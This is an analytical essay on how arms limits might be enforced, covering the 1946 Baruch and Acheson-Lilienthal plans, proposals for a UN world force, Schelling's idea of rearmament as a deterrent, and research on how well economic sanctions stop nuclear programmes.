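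One of the group used an imaginary country called Ruritania to illustrate what would happen next. As Wu recounts it, the ruler sends soldiers to expel the authority's staff and seize its plant, but he still needs about a year to make a bomb. In the meantime, the other countries ask what happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first.

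This is an objection to premise 2, that the violator holds the strongest weapon. For about a year, Ruritania would have a stolen factory but no bomb, so ordinary bombers would be enough to stop it. The plan relied on the timely denial described earlier.

The consultants also prepared for the whole system to fail. They wanted the authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state could gain a large lead by seizing those on its territory. Their report, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, assured Americans that a warning would give them time to take over nearby facilities and prepare for atomic war. This plan also weakens premise 1, because states that obeyed the limit would have no bombs but could start making them about as soon as the violator did.

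The plan works much better against Ruritania than against a great power. In 1941 the German army, with the advantage of surprise, took more than five months to reach the outskirts of Moscow and never got near the Urals. An enforcer trying to reach a plant deep inside the Soviet Union might have used up the whole year. Bombers could have got there faster, but only if their crews knew where the plant was and could get through the air defences.

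### Baruch's demand for sure punishment

In March 1946, President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN commission. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme but wanted to add penalties, because he thought that warning of a violation was not enough. Wu reports that Baruch estimated the warning time at three months to a year and expected new technology to shorten it. The consultants and the committee that supervised them all opposed penalties. David Lilienthal, who had led the consultants, conceded that their plan would only provide warning but replied that absolute security was impossible. Truman sided with Baruch.

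Baruch (1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June. He said that a country needed more than words to reassure it before it gave up any "winning weapons". It needed a guarantee against anyone who broke the atomic rules, against illegal users of germs or gas, and perhaps against war itself.

This states the argument's first premise as a bargaining position. The United States would not disarm unless something else protected it. The demand extends beyond atomic weapons because, once every bomb is gone, the strongest remaining weapon may be a very large army, which the Soviet Union had. Baruch had wanted to negotiate the abolition of all major weapons at once, but according to Wu, Secretary of State James Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake.

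Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing one of the authority's plants, interfering with its work and running a dangerous project without a licence. Governments would therefore have grounds to punish a violator well before it had a bomb. He thought a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

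He left governments to decide how severe the penalties should be, but wanted them to be as immediate and certain as possible. In the previous section's model, this meant raising r, the chance of a response, and making sure the response came before the weapon was ready. He also suggested punishing individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg, which would have penalized the people who made the decision.

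The plan would not have given the enforcers atomic bombs. The United States, the only country that had them, would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls and punishments were working. The international authority would study atomic explosives to recognise illegal work, but the consultants had not envisaged an international stockpile. Once the system was complete, anyone punishing a violator would have had to use conventional forces.

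### The quarrel over the veto

Baruch proposed that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to develop atomic weapons, saying that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." Otherwise a violator could have vetoed its own penalties, and the states most likely to build a bomb soon were permanent members of the Security Council.

This reversed the American position of the year before, when the United States had insisted on a veto in the UN Charter. Wu quotes the scholar Ruth Russell, who explains that American officials had looked for ways to let the Security Council override one permanent member, but gave up because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into an unknown future war without its consent.

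The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. States would sign a convention banning the bomb, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators under their own jurisdiction. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In July he rejected the American proposal on the veto and said his government could not accept anything that weakened the unanimity of the permanent members on matters of peace and security.

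American negotiators replied that states would join the scheme freely and that the exception would cover only atomic energy. In 1947 the Soviet Union made a small concession, proposing that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The proposal concerned the body's own work, not punishment by the Security Council, but Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to find out what the phrase meant.

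The veto was a major obstacle, but the talks would probably have failed even without it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, citing growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The two sides also disagreed about who should own the nuclear plants and when the United States should give up its bombs. Wu cites a historian's view that the veto dispute let Moscow oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because it concerned basic political differences between the two countries rather than the technical substance of the controls. The commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

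### Would the punishment have been a war?

According to an official history quoted by Wu, Baruch regarded penalties as indispensable and recognised that war, "the ultimate penalty", might be necessary. Among his military advisers, General Spaatz supported sanctions, but General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz did not.

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, thought the demand made no sense against a great power and called the talk of enforcement "paper talk". He spent three hours explaining why to an adviser to the American delegation at the UN on 2 November 1946. According to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Acheson said that no sanction was automatic. The possible violator on every American's mind was the Soviet Union. If it broke a treaty, he said, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal power, and there would be war. He pointed out that this was the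 situation they were already in without a treaty.

Acheson's objection does not refute the three premises. The states that obey the limit may need a sanction strong enough to stop a great power, even if no treaty can provide one.

Baruch's side had the reasonable reply that a threat of war can prevent the war if the violator believes it. That belief depends on what the enforcers stand to lose. Suppose they would lose 300 by going to war and 200 by tolerating the violation. They would rather not fight, the violator can work this out, and no voting rule changes either number. If they would lose 400 by tolerating the violation, they would fight, perhaps even over a veto. Abolishing the veto would matter mainly to governments near the borderline, which might join a war only if the UN had authorised it.

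The Americans also looked for a way around the vote. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets states defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack without waiting for the Security Council. Wu describes an American memorandum suggesting that an atomic treaty could define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some of the preparations for one. Seizing a plant might then entitle other states to respond at once. By November, Baruch's staff were trying to read Article 51 as an obligation to respond as well as a right. Ross records that Acheson did not think this very important, presumably because signing a treaty would not make an unwilling government fight.

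Acheson said the United States obviously had to set up an enforcement system but should not rely on it too heavily. He put more faith in having people of many nationalities run the mines and plants together, because he thought ordinary inspectors would discover a bomb programme only when it was nearly finished.

### Automatic atomic retaliation

William Fox, a political scientist at Yale, came closest to stating the whole argument in "International Control of Atomic Weapons", his chapter in the 1946 book *The Absolute Weapon*. He reasoned that if nobody else had any bombs, a state that secretly built some would have the rest of the world at its mercy. A complete ban would also remove atomic retaliation, the only sanction he thought strong enough to stop that state.

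Fox proposed that the members of the UN should promise at once to retaliate with atomic weapons against any state that used the bomb without the Security Council's permission. Every state that possessed the bomb would have to take part, and none would wait for a vote. He thought retaliation would deter only if an attacker expected it to be immediate and certain. To avoid the veto, he relied on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which also interested Baruch's staff. He credited the idea of a single general pact to E. L. Woodward, a professor at Oxford.

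Retaliation alone would produce what he called "half-peace", in which states with huge arsenals provoked one another until one preferred war. So he wanted a second step, a strict ceiling on bombs. The world's total should be only slightly more than enough to make the largest state surrender, and each country should have far fewer.

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 100 bombs to defeat the largest state, and five countries have 22 each. A country that attacks with its 22 cannot win and faces 88 in return. To reach 100 on its own, it would have to build another 78 without anyone noticing. In a world with no bombs at all, ten hidden ones might be enough to dictate terms. If inspectors missed ten bombs, the mistake would therefore be disastrous under a complete ban but tolerable under Fox's ceiling.

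His solution therefore gives up premise 1, because the states that obey the limit stay armed and a violator does not become the only armed state. It also shows that enforcement can be "at least as strong" as an aggressor's weapons without using as many. Fox quoted Oppenheimer's testimony to the Senate that a country with very few bombs could put any other out of action. If so, the obedient states need only enough bombs to ruin an attacker, even if the attacker has more.

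Fox's scheme threatens retaliation for using a bomb, but an arms limit usually has to stop states from building one. If inspectors found illegal bombs, Fox would have relied on political pressure and on all other states rearming. He also admitted that a ceiling might be harder to check than a ban, since any bomb found under a ban is illegal.

A promise to retaliate for an attack on another country is also hard to believe. A government whose own cities were intact would have to bomb a country that might still have enough bombs to strike back. Fox wanted to make retaliation automatic, but each government would still have to order its own forces to act, and could decide to stay out when the attack came.

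In 1946, moreover, only the United States had the bomb, so there were no other holders to join a pact. Fox thought the ceiling would probably have to wait until other countries had built their own bombs. The United States could instead have given a few to the other great powers, but he did not expect Americans to agree to that.

### Who would restrain the enforcer?

The argument also applies to the enforcer. If only an international police force had atomic bombs, no state could stop a commander who misused them. Fox thought that governments might come to fear a powerful world authority more than they feared each other. He also thought it dangerous to create a central force before there was a central system of justice that people in different countries accepted.

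Davies answered that the force would serve an impartial authority and carry out the law. This answer depends on his comparison with the police, which Acheson gave a reason to doubt. He told Ross that a government works when about 95 per cent of the people accept it and fails when 20 per cent do not, citing British rule in Ireland, Palestine and India as examples. A police force can handle a few criminals, but a great power and its allies would be much more than 20 per cent of the world.

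A national enforcer raises the same fear. Under Baruch's timetable, the United States would have kept its bombs until it was satisfied that the system worked. Fox doubted that any great power would simply trust American assurances, especially while Washington decided for itself what counted as aggression. He thought many governments would feel safer if another country could also have the bomb, and so would not sign a treaty that made the American monopoly permanent.

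One way to reduce the danger is to divide control. Suppose the police force's bombs are in five countries and nobody can use them unless all five agree. No single government can then misuse them, but any of the five that is friendly to a violator can block their use, which brings back the veto. Letting one commander release the bombs alone would remove the veto, but also the protection against misuse by that commander. Requiring four votes out of five would reduce both problems but remove neither. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn later designed a world force with safeguards of this kind, and the strategist Thomas Schelling questioned how it would behave (see the next section).

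### Does only like deter like?

The United States unintentionally tested premise 3 in 1969. On 25 November President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He ordered the American stockpile destroyed and confined research to defensive work such as vaccines, and three months later he extended the decision to toxins. The treaty banning these weapons did not open for signature until 1972, and the Soviet Union had made no matching promise. The United States was therefore giving up its ability to retaliate in kind against a biological attack while other countries remained free to make biological weapons.

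Giving up biological weapons would have been reckless if nothing else could deter a biological attack. But the government's review had found that these weapons worked slowly and unpredictably, and American leaders believed they had a better deterrent. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled asking why the country should not keep a few germs to deter others, and Nixon answering that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

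Nixon did not apply the same reasoning to poison gas. In the same announcement he promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile for retaliation. The military case for keeping it was that soldiers who expect a gas attack have to fight in masks and heavy suits, which slow them down. If their army cannot reply with gas, the enemy can fight without this gear, and a nuclear threat does not remove that advantage on the battlefield. So matching in kind can make sense when a weapon gives its user an advantage that only the same weapon can cancel. In 1991, however, President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical retaliation as well once a global ban came into force.

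A defender of the argument can reply that Nixon replaced biological weapons with something stronger. His decision refutes the idea that enforcers need the same weapon as the violator, but it is consistent with the claim that they need one at least as powerful. The argument is therefore most persuasive when the violator's weapon is the most powerful one available, as the atomic bomb seemed to be in 1946 and as some people expect very advanced AI to be.

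Yet greater strength can make a threat less believable. A president might order a nuclear strike after a germ attack that killed a million people, but would be much less likely to do so after an attack that killed 50, or on discovering an illegal fermenter. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme while the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads. The American arsenal may have deterred Soviet leaders from using biological weapons, but it did not prevent the expansion.

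## Could an international force, or the threat of rearmament, police a disarmed world?

Even if the great powers had settled their quarrels of 1946 and scrapped their nuclear weapons and most of their armies, they would still have needed a way to stop a state that secretly rearmed. In the 1950s and early 1960s, several Americans proposed giving the United Nations a force stronger than any country's. The strategist Thomas Schelling expected such a force to have many of the same problems as a national one. He also asked whether disarmed states could deter one another because each knew how to rebuild its weapons.

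### A world army with nuclear weapons in reserve

The most detailed plan for a central force is *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor. They wrote it as a set of amendments to the UN Charter. World Federalist Movement-Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* still recommends it to anyone who wants to know what would make the Charter effective. States would disarm until they had only police forces. An executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council. The UN would have the world's only army, with 200,000 to 600,000 full-time soldiers and up to 1.2 million reservists.

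These soldiers would not normally have nuclear weapons. A separate UN agency would keep some in reserve, and the General Assembly could release them if a state had used a nuclear weapon or was about to use one.

The reserve was meant to counter bombs that inspectors had missed. *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (The Harvard Crimson, 1955) reported that Sohn had called for a UN force with enough atomic weapons to offset any that the big powers hid. In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American journal Daedalus, the physicist Bernard Feld repeated estimates that the Soviet Union could hide enough material for 50 to 500 large hydrogen bombs with little chance of discovery. By Fox's reasoning, the UN would not have had to match that number, but enough of its reserve would have had to survive a surprise attack to ruin the attacker. The UN would therefore have had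 to scatter or bury its bombs, much as the superpowers did.

The rule for releasing the weapons, like Fox's pact, did not cover a state that had secretly built bombs but threatened nobody, so the army would have had to stop such a state with ordinary weapons.

Clark and Sohn tried hard to prevent any country from taking control of the international force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), which came out of a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, lists their safeguards. No nationality could make up more than 3 per cent of the force, so at least 34 countries would have had to supply soldiers. Citizens of the 12 most populous states could not hold the top commands, and none of those states could host a base.

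### The American plan of 1961

The US government proposed its own version in September 1961, when President Kennedy presented a three-stage disarmament programme to the UN General Assembly. As national forces shrank, a UN Peace Force would grow until no state could challenge it. Lincoln Bloomfield, who edited a 1963 symposium on international forces, wrote in his *Foreword* that this amounted to limited world government under another name. He suspected that Western governments had proposed it without fully understanding what it implied.

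Kennedy's officials never settled whether the force would have nuclear weapons. Musto (2020), in *Atoms for Police*, found that Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had asked for the promise to destroy all weapons of mass destruction to be removed from a draft of the plan, because the UN might need some. The Soviet Union objected during talks that summer and again at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1962, where it accused Washington of trying to prolong the nuclear threat.

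The American delegate at Geneva, Arthur Dean, asked what would happen if somebody hid or secretly built a few bombs after everyone else had disarmed. He said that a UN force without nuclear weapons would keep the mice in their cages while the lions roamed free. India wanted the force to have only light arms. Britain supported the Americans but, like Canada, privately pressed them to explain what they meant. The Kennedy administration eventually let the idea drop.

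People in both superpowers feared that the force would attack them. The Soviet government pointed to the overthrow and murder of the Congo's leader, Patrice Lumumba, which it blamed on UN troops. The *Cincinnati Enquirer* thought it easy to imagine the UN force going into action against the United States.

An earlier American scheme avoided this fear by making the force harmless to the great powers. In 1956 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, suggested a UN air wing with small nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would each have kept a squadron at its own base with its own crews, and the UN could not have used a squadron without that country's vote. Stassen admitted that the plan might be "largely symbolic". The force might have frightened a small country, but it could not have enforced a limit against any of the three states that supplied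 the bombs.

### What could the force credibly threaten?

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling warned against expecting much success in finding an ideal strategy for a world force, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had found it hard to devise their own. *Character and Mission* quotes his argument that any force that was more than ceremonial would still need a strategy, and that states would make the choice of that strategy a central issue in world politics.

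The force would have to deter very different acts. A great power might invade a neighbour, build a few bombs in secret, or refuse to let inspectors into a factory. Nobody would believe a threat to destroy its cities for refusing an inspection.

The force could send soldiers to open the gate, and in a small country that would probably be enough. But 600,000 soldiers could not occupy the Soviet Union or the United States, which had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945. Against a state that size, blockades and air raids on particular plants would probably be the most useful responses. They might be strong enough if they came early, but commanders would need to know which plants to hit and have permission to hit them.

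Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, asks whether a world authority would have the weaknesses people saw in Western defence policy. The authority's threat of massive retaliation might not be credible, an enemy might destroy its forces in a surprise attack, and its members might be unable to agree on a terrible response to a small or undramatic violation.

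Even planning would be awkward for an international force. Schelling observed in 1963 that NATO could not openly plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. A UN staff would find it harder, since every serious war plan it wrote would describe an attack on one of its own members, and officers from that country might be present.

### Bases, supplies and loyalty

Any choice of bases would have had a serious drawback. Sohn suggested islands such as Malta, Iceland, Zanzibar and Cyprus, which the UN could defend easily and where no large host could seize its weapons. Cyprus, the closest of these to the arms factories of the Urals, is about 3,000 km from them. Schelling suggested putting the force inside the large industrial countries instead. Troops stationed near a factory could occupy it within hours, but the host's police could surround their barracks just as quickly.

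A host country would be especially tempted to seize a base that held nuclear weapons. Suppose the UN divided 100 bombs equally among ten countries. A host that seized its ten and could make them work would become the only nuclear-armed state, with no breakout time. The UN would still have 90, but it would have to decide whether to use them against a country that could strike back.

A state could also disable the force without attacking it. If the UN bought its aircraft from American and Soviet factories, either government could ground part of the fleet by withholding spare parts. *Character and Mission* argues that an unchallengeable force would have to be safe from this. The UN would then need to control factories and raw materials as well as soldiers, which would make it much more like a world government.

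The soldiers might not obey, either. *Character and Mission* mentions the French Foreign Legion. The French government disbanded some of the Legion's paratroop battalions in 1961 because it feared mutiny. Those soldiers were foreigners serving a single government under French officers, whereas a UN soldier might have to bomb his own country on the orders of a committee.

Sohn thought that putting the international force under a committee of five or seven commanders, preferably all from small countries, would prevent any one general from seizing power. Such a committee might also be too slow or divided to fight. Schelling recalled that the Roman senate, which distrusted its generals, had made two of them command on alternate days during Hannibal's invasion.

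James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the American bomb project, had seen the same problem before the first bomb was ready. According to Musto, he sketched a plan in 1944 for an international arsenal in Canada with 10,000 guards, who could use the bombs on any country that tried to take them, including Canada and the United States. By October 1945 he had become more worried about the guards, and he wrote to Clark that an ideology or a leader might capture the small group that controlled the bombs.

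Despite these objections, a world force could probably have enforced a limit against most small and medium-sized states. To enforce one against a great power, it would need to be strong enough to defeat that power, and then anyone who gained control of it could threaten every country. States might feel safer if they could rebuild their own weapons in an emergency, but this ability would also help them resist the force when it was enforcing the treaty.

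### Rearmament as the sanction

Sohn's own essay in the 1960 issue of Daedalus deals with a more modest treaty that has inspectors and courts but no world army. He wanted penalties to fit the offence and to start small. If a company broke the rules, its government would punish it. If a government disputed a charge, for example by claiming that a paramilitary unit was a training camp for athletes, a special tribunal would decide. In one version, the tribunal had three Western, three Communist and three neutral judges.

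A government that defied the tribunal would face economic sanctions, including frozen assets and the loss of trade and aid. Sohn expected these to work against small states, and even fairly large ones if the superpowers did not interfere. He thought they might achieve nothing against a superpower. The other states would then threaten to cancel the treaty and, if that failed, would rearm "at least to the extent necessary to even up the balance".

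Rearming in response to a violation is a restorative measure, which Iklé thought was a poor deterrent. Sohn expected it to work better because states would accept a treaty only if it was well balanced and they all wanted it to last. A violator would therefore lose something valuable and also take the blame for a new arms race.

Sohn did not want each state to decide for itself that the treaty no longer applied, since a government that wanted to rearm could accuse a rival of cheating as an excuse. A state would first have to prove its case to the tribunal, though in an emergency the judges could let it begin rearming before they ruled.

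Schelling also thought that the main sanction behind an arms agreement was each side's expectation that if it stopped abstaining, the other would too. His example in 1960 was the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun in 1958, with no treaty and no inspectors. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. It had responded as expected, but the Soviet Union had prepared in advance and so had a lead of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing.

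Schelling applied this reasoning to a fully disarmed world in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1962). A treaty can destroy weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them, so disarmed states that went to war could rearm as they fought. The United States had done much the same after 1939, when it had almost none of the munitions it later used in the Second World War. Schelling concluded that deterrence would still exist after total disarmament. Its stability would depend on how much a state could gain from a head start in rearming, and therefore on whether the state that fell behind could still finish its weapons. Negotiators would need to consider the number and location of standby factories as well as the weapons they were banning.

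In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell used a similar idea to argue for abolishing nuclear weapons. Under what he called "weaponless deterrence", states would give up their bombs but openly keep the ability to rebuild them, perhaps within weeks. A state would have little reason to cheat if its rivals could soon catch up. Schell would also have allowed defences against nuclear attack, which would be nearly useless against thousands of warheads but might stop a handful. A cheating state would therefore have to build many more bombs before it could threaten anyone.

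### Six months against nine

Suppose two disarmed states could rebuild a small nuclear force, one in six months and the other in nine. If either starts, the other discovers this and starts its own work D months later, with any wait for a tribunal included in D.

If the slower state cheats, it will be ready in month 9, and its rival will be ready six months after it starts to respond. The slower state is deterred if its rival responds within three months, because the rival will then finish first. If it can hide its work for five months, it will finish two months ahead and may think the risk worthwhile.

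If the faster state cheats, it will be ready in month 6 and the slower one in month D + 9, so the slower state is exposed for D + 3 months. Even if the slower state responds immediately, its rival will have a nuclear monopoly for three months.

| Who cheats | Other side responds after (D) | Cheat ready | Other side ready | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower state | 1 month | Month 9 | Month 7 | Faster state, by 2 months |
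| Slower state | 3 months | Month 9 | Month 9 | Neither |
| Slower state | 5 months | Month 9 | Month 11 | Slower state, by 2 months |
| Faster state | 0 months | Month 6 | Month 9 | Faster state, by 3 months |
| Faster state | 1 month | Month 6 | Month 10 | Faster state, by 4 months |
| Faster state | 5 months | Month 6 | Month 14 | Faster state, by 8 months |

The danger during those months depends on whether the slower state's plants survive. Suppose the faster state cheats and the slower one responds after a month. The faster state finishes a bomb in month 6 and another each month after that, and each bomb can destroy one plant. It will have four bombs before the slower state is ready in month 10. If the slower state has four plants or fewer, all in known places, its rival can destroy them all and keep its monopoly. If it has five, or one that its rival cannot find, it can still finish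 some weapons and retaliate. The faster state would then have only four months to exploit its lead and would have to expect retaliation afterwards.

Surviving plants do not help the slower state if it gives in to threats. Its rival could leave the plants alone and threaten to destroy a city unless work on them stopped. Inspection also makes plants harder to hide, because inspectors who can confirm that a plant is idle also know where it is.

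The slower state could also attack with ordinary aircraft during the five months between discovering the violation in month 1 and its rival getting a bomb in month 6. A raid that delayed the faster state by more than four months would reverse the lead. But the faster state could also bomb the slower one's plants, so both would have a reason to strike first.

Giving both states the same rebuilding time would remove the three-month handicap, but the state that started first would still lead by D. Lengthening the rebuilding time for both would give other states more time to intervene before the first bomb was ready, but it would not shorten that lead.

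### Would a crisis start the race?

By 2009 politicians were again discussing the abolition of nuclear weapons, but Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that hardly anyone was studying what would happen if war broke out in a disarmed world. He argued that analysts would need a schedule of how many weapons each government could produce and when, rather than a single rebuilding time. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but he thought India might need only a few weeks or less at the time he was writing.

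Schelling also doubted that inspectors could find everything. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that only a whistle-blower was likely to reveal it. He expected any "responsible" government to make sure it had material available for a crisis, and to assume that other governments had done the same.

If war looked likely, each government would therefore fear that its rivals were already rebuilding. The first to succeed might bomb the others' facilities and demand surrender, or threaten a nuclear attack unless they let its inspectors or saboteurs search for their laboratories and materials. Either way, it could regard itself as acting in self-defence. Schelling predicted "a nervous world" in which every crisis would be a nuclear crisis. He preferred the existing one, where the main nuclear powers had large forces that could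 survive an attack and so had less reason to hurry.

Alex Bollfrass, who worked on nuclear abolition at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, replied that governments could resist the urge to race to rearm. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009) argues that a few nuclear weapons can do less than Schelling feared, because they destroy cities, while wars end when armies are beaten. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and took Richmond, but the South kept fighting until its armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon.

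His other argument is that the major powers would not have reached zero unless they had stopped believing that a few bombs could decide everything. By then, relations between Washington and Moscow would have improved, and governments would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. They would still have plans to rearm, but would weigh the consequences before carrying them out.

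Bollfrass is right that a short nuclear monopoly does not guarantee victory. In the example above, the faster state gains much less if its rival has hidden plants and a strong air force. But a government may give in to save its cities even if its army is undefeated. The friendly relations that made disarmament possible might also have ended by the time of the crisis, perhaps under leaders who had never agreed with disarmament. And a swift conventional response would be hardest to organise against the United States or Russia, the two states he thought most able to cheat.

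Schelling suggested one way to stop a race that had already begun. The rivals could agree to rearm together, each building a small deterrent force under the inspectors who had been checking that they were disarmed. The result would be close to the ceiling on bombs that Fox had recommended in 1946.

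## Can economic penalties stop a weapons programme?

If economic sanctions can persuade a state to give up a nuclear weapons programme, then the sanctions that enforce an arms limit do not have to be as destructive as the weapons it restricts. But as Roberts recounts, Fred Iklé thought economic sanctions would probably fail without military ones behind them, and would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones.

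### How often do economic sanctions work?

The best-known evidence is a collection of sanctions cases that researchers in Washington began assembling in 1982. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases, from the blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. The researchers counted some cases more than once because the goals differed or changed, and they judged 70 of the resulting 204 observations, or 34 per cent, to be successes.

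*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* uses a modest definition of success. It scores each case from one to four on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts nine or more as a success. A country that achieved part of its aim with substantial help from sanctions would score nine (three times three) and just qualify, even if its army had also helped. A country that achieved everything while its sanctions contributed little would score eight (four times two), which counts as a failure.

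Success depended heavily on what the sanctioning country demanded. Sanctions succeeded in about half of the attempts to win a modest change, such as the release of a political prisoner, and in 31 per cent of the attempts to weaken a country's military potential, the category that includes nuclear programmes. Military or covert action accompanied 78 per cent of the successes in that category, but only 35 per cent of the failures. Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions with helping to turn South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and Iraq away from nuclear weapons.

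In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) rechecked the 40 successes claimed among 115 cases in the dataset's second edition and accepted only five. He counted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of what was demanded, the concession followed sanctions or the threat of them, and no other explanation was more credible. He attributed 18 of the other claimed successes to force, including invasions and foreign-backed coups, found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and judged three unclear. He then removed trade disputes, wartime blockades and duplicates from the whole dataset, which left 85 cases and a success rate of 6 per cent.

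Britain and the UN imposed sanctions on Rhodesia after its white minority government declared independence in 1965, and white rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and colleagues counted this as a success for sanctions. Pape argued in reply that the sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years, and that the government sought a settlement only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese weapons.

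Kimberly Ann Elliott, who helped build the dataset, replied in 1998 that her team had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it alone. Pape maintained his criticism in his rejoinder, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Both sides have a point because they were answering different questions. Pape's standard is better for testing whether a weak sanction can work by itself, but he re-examined only the claimed successes, so his recount could lower the number of successes but not raise it.

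The dataset's policy lessons are also open to dispute. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury, 1998) analysed the same cases with a different statistical method and found problems that significantly affected the recommendations.

Pape found little sign that heavier sanctions work better. Eight of his 85 cases cost the target at least 4.6 per cent of its national income, and only one of these was a clear success, India's partial closure of its border with Nepal. He argued that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, that governments find substitutes for lost imports, and that rulers can push the losses onto people with little power. In Rhodesia, black incomes fell while white living standards rose. Hufbauer and colleagues, by contrast, found in their 2007 edition that the cost to the target was one of the more reliable predictors of success.

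Both findings are hard to interpret because a threat that works may never be carried out, so the loss a country suffers is a poor measure of the loss its government feared. South Korea is one of Pape's five successes, and its recorded economic loss was zero. If it had defied the threat and suffered for it, the data would have shown a heavy sanction that failed.

### The states that never start

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that most of the successes of nuclear sanctions are invisible, because a government that expects sanctions to hurt badly will not start a weapons programme and so never has to be punished. The governments that do start are mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, and they rarely give in. Because of this selection effect, the cases that researchers can observe are not typical of the governments that faced the threat.

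Miller dates the change to the late 1970s. In 1976 the US Congress passed a law cutting off economic and military aid to countries that imported or exported uranium enrichment technology without accepting full safeguards. The next year it extended the penalty to reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and to nuclear tests. Presidents could waive the penalties, but a government considering a bomb now had much more reason to expect them. In the model used earlier, the laws raised r, the chance of a response.

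To test the argument, Miller analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and compiled his own list of American nonproliferation sanctions. He measured how exposed each country was by its economic and military dependence on the United States. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), reports three main results:

- Since the late 1970s, states that depend on the United States have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.
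- The sanctions that Washington actually imposed have mostly failed.
- The deterrent effect of possible sanctions accounts for much of the decline in new programmes.

Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the decades after, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a profile Brown University published when Miller finished his thesis.

The success rate of imposed sanctions can be misleading because it leaves out the governments that the threat deterred. In an invented example, 20 governments each value a bomb at 100. Twelve depend on the enforcer and expect to lose 150 if they start a programme. The other eight trade little with it and expect to lose 30. Once the threat is credible, only the eight start programmes. The enforcer sanctions all eight, and one gives up its programme. The success rate among imposed sanctions is one in eight,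 or 12.5 per cent. But the policy has prevented or ended 13 of the 20 programmes that would have existed without the threat, or 65 per cent.

Countries dependent on the United States are often its allies, and a state under American protection has less need of a bomb, so it might not start a programme even without the threat of sanctions. But this doesn't easily explain why dependence began to matter more in the late 1970s, since the United States had protected many of the same states before then. A harder problem is that the NPT was still fairly new at the time, and nuclear exporters had agreed on stricter rules during the 1970s. These changes may explain part of the decline in new programmes. New programmes are also so rare that a few cases can greatly affect the statistics.

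Other specialists have mostly found the argument persuasive. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on Miller's later book. In the roundtable, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions since the mid-1970s "convincing".

### Two allies that gave way

South Korea and Taiwan began exploring nuclear weapons before the American laws existed, so they can show what happens when a dependent state has already started.

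President Park Chung Hee of South Korea began to consider nuclear weapons after the United States withdrew 20,000 troops from his country in 1971, because he feared that the rest would follow and leave South Korea to face North Korea alone. His government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have given it a source of plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a South Korean power reactor, and American officials warned that the whole relationship was at risk. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also applied pressure. South Korea cancelled the French plant in early 1976.

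The economic part of this threat was fairly small. The larger part was the possible loss of protection from about 40,000 American troops. Park wanted a bomb in case that protection ended, but trying to build one might have made it end sooner. The United States could therefore threaten to take away roughly as much security as the weapon would provide. Few enforcers have this kind of power over a violator. Pape called the causes of South Korea's decision "quite unclear", and counted the case as a success for sanctions only because he lacked firm evidence for another explanation.

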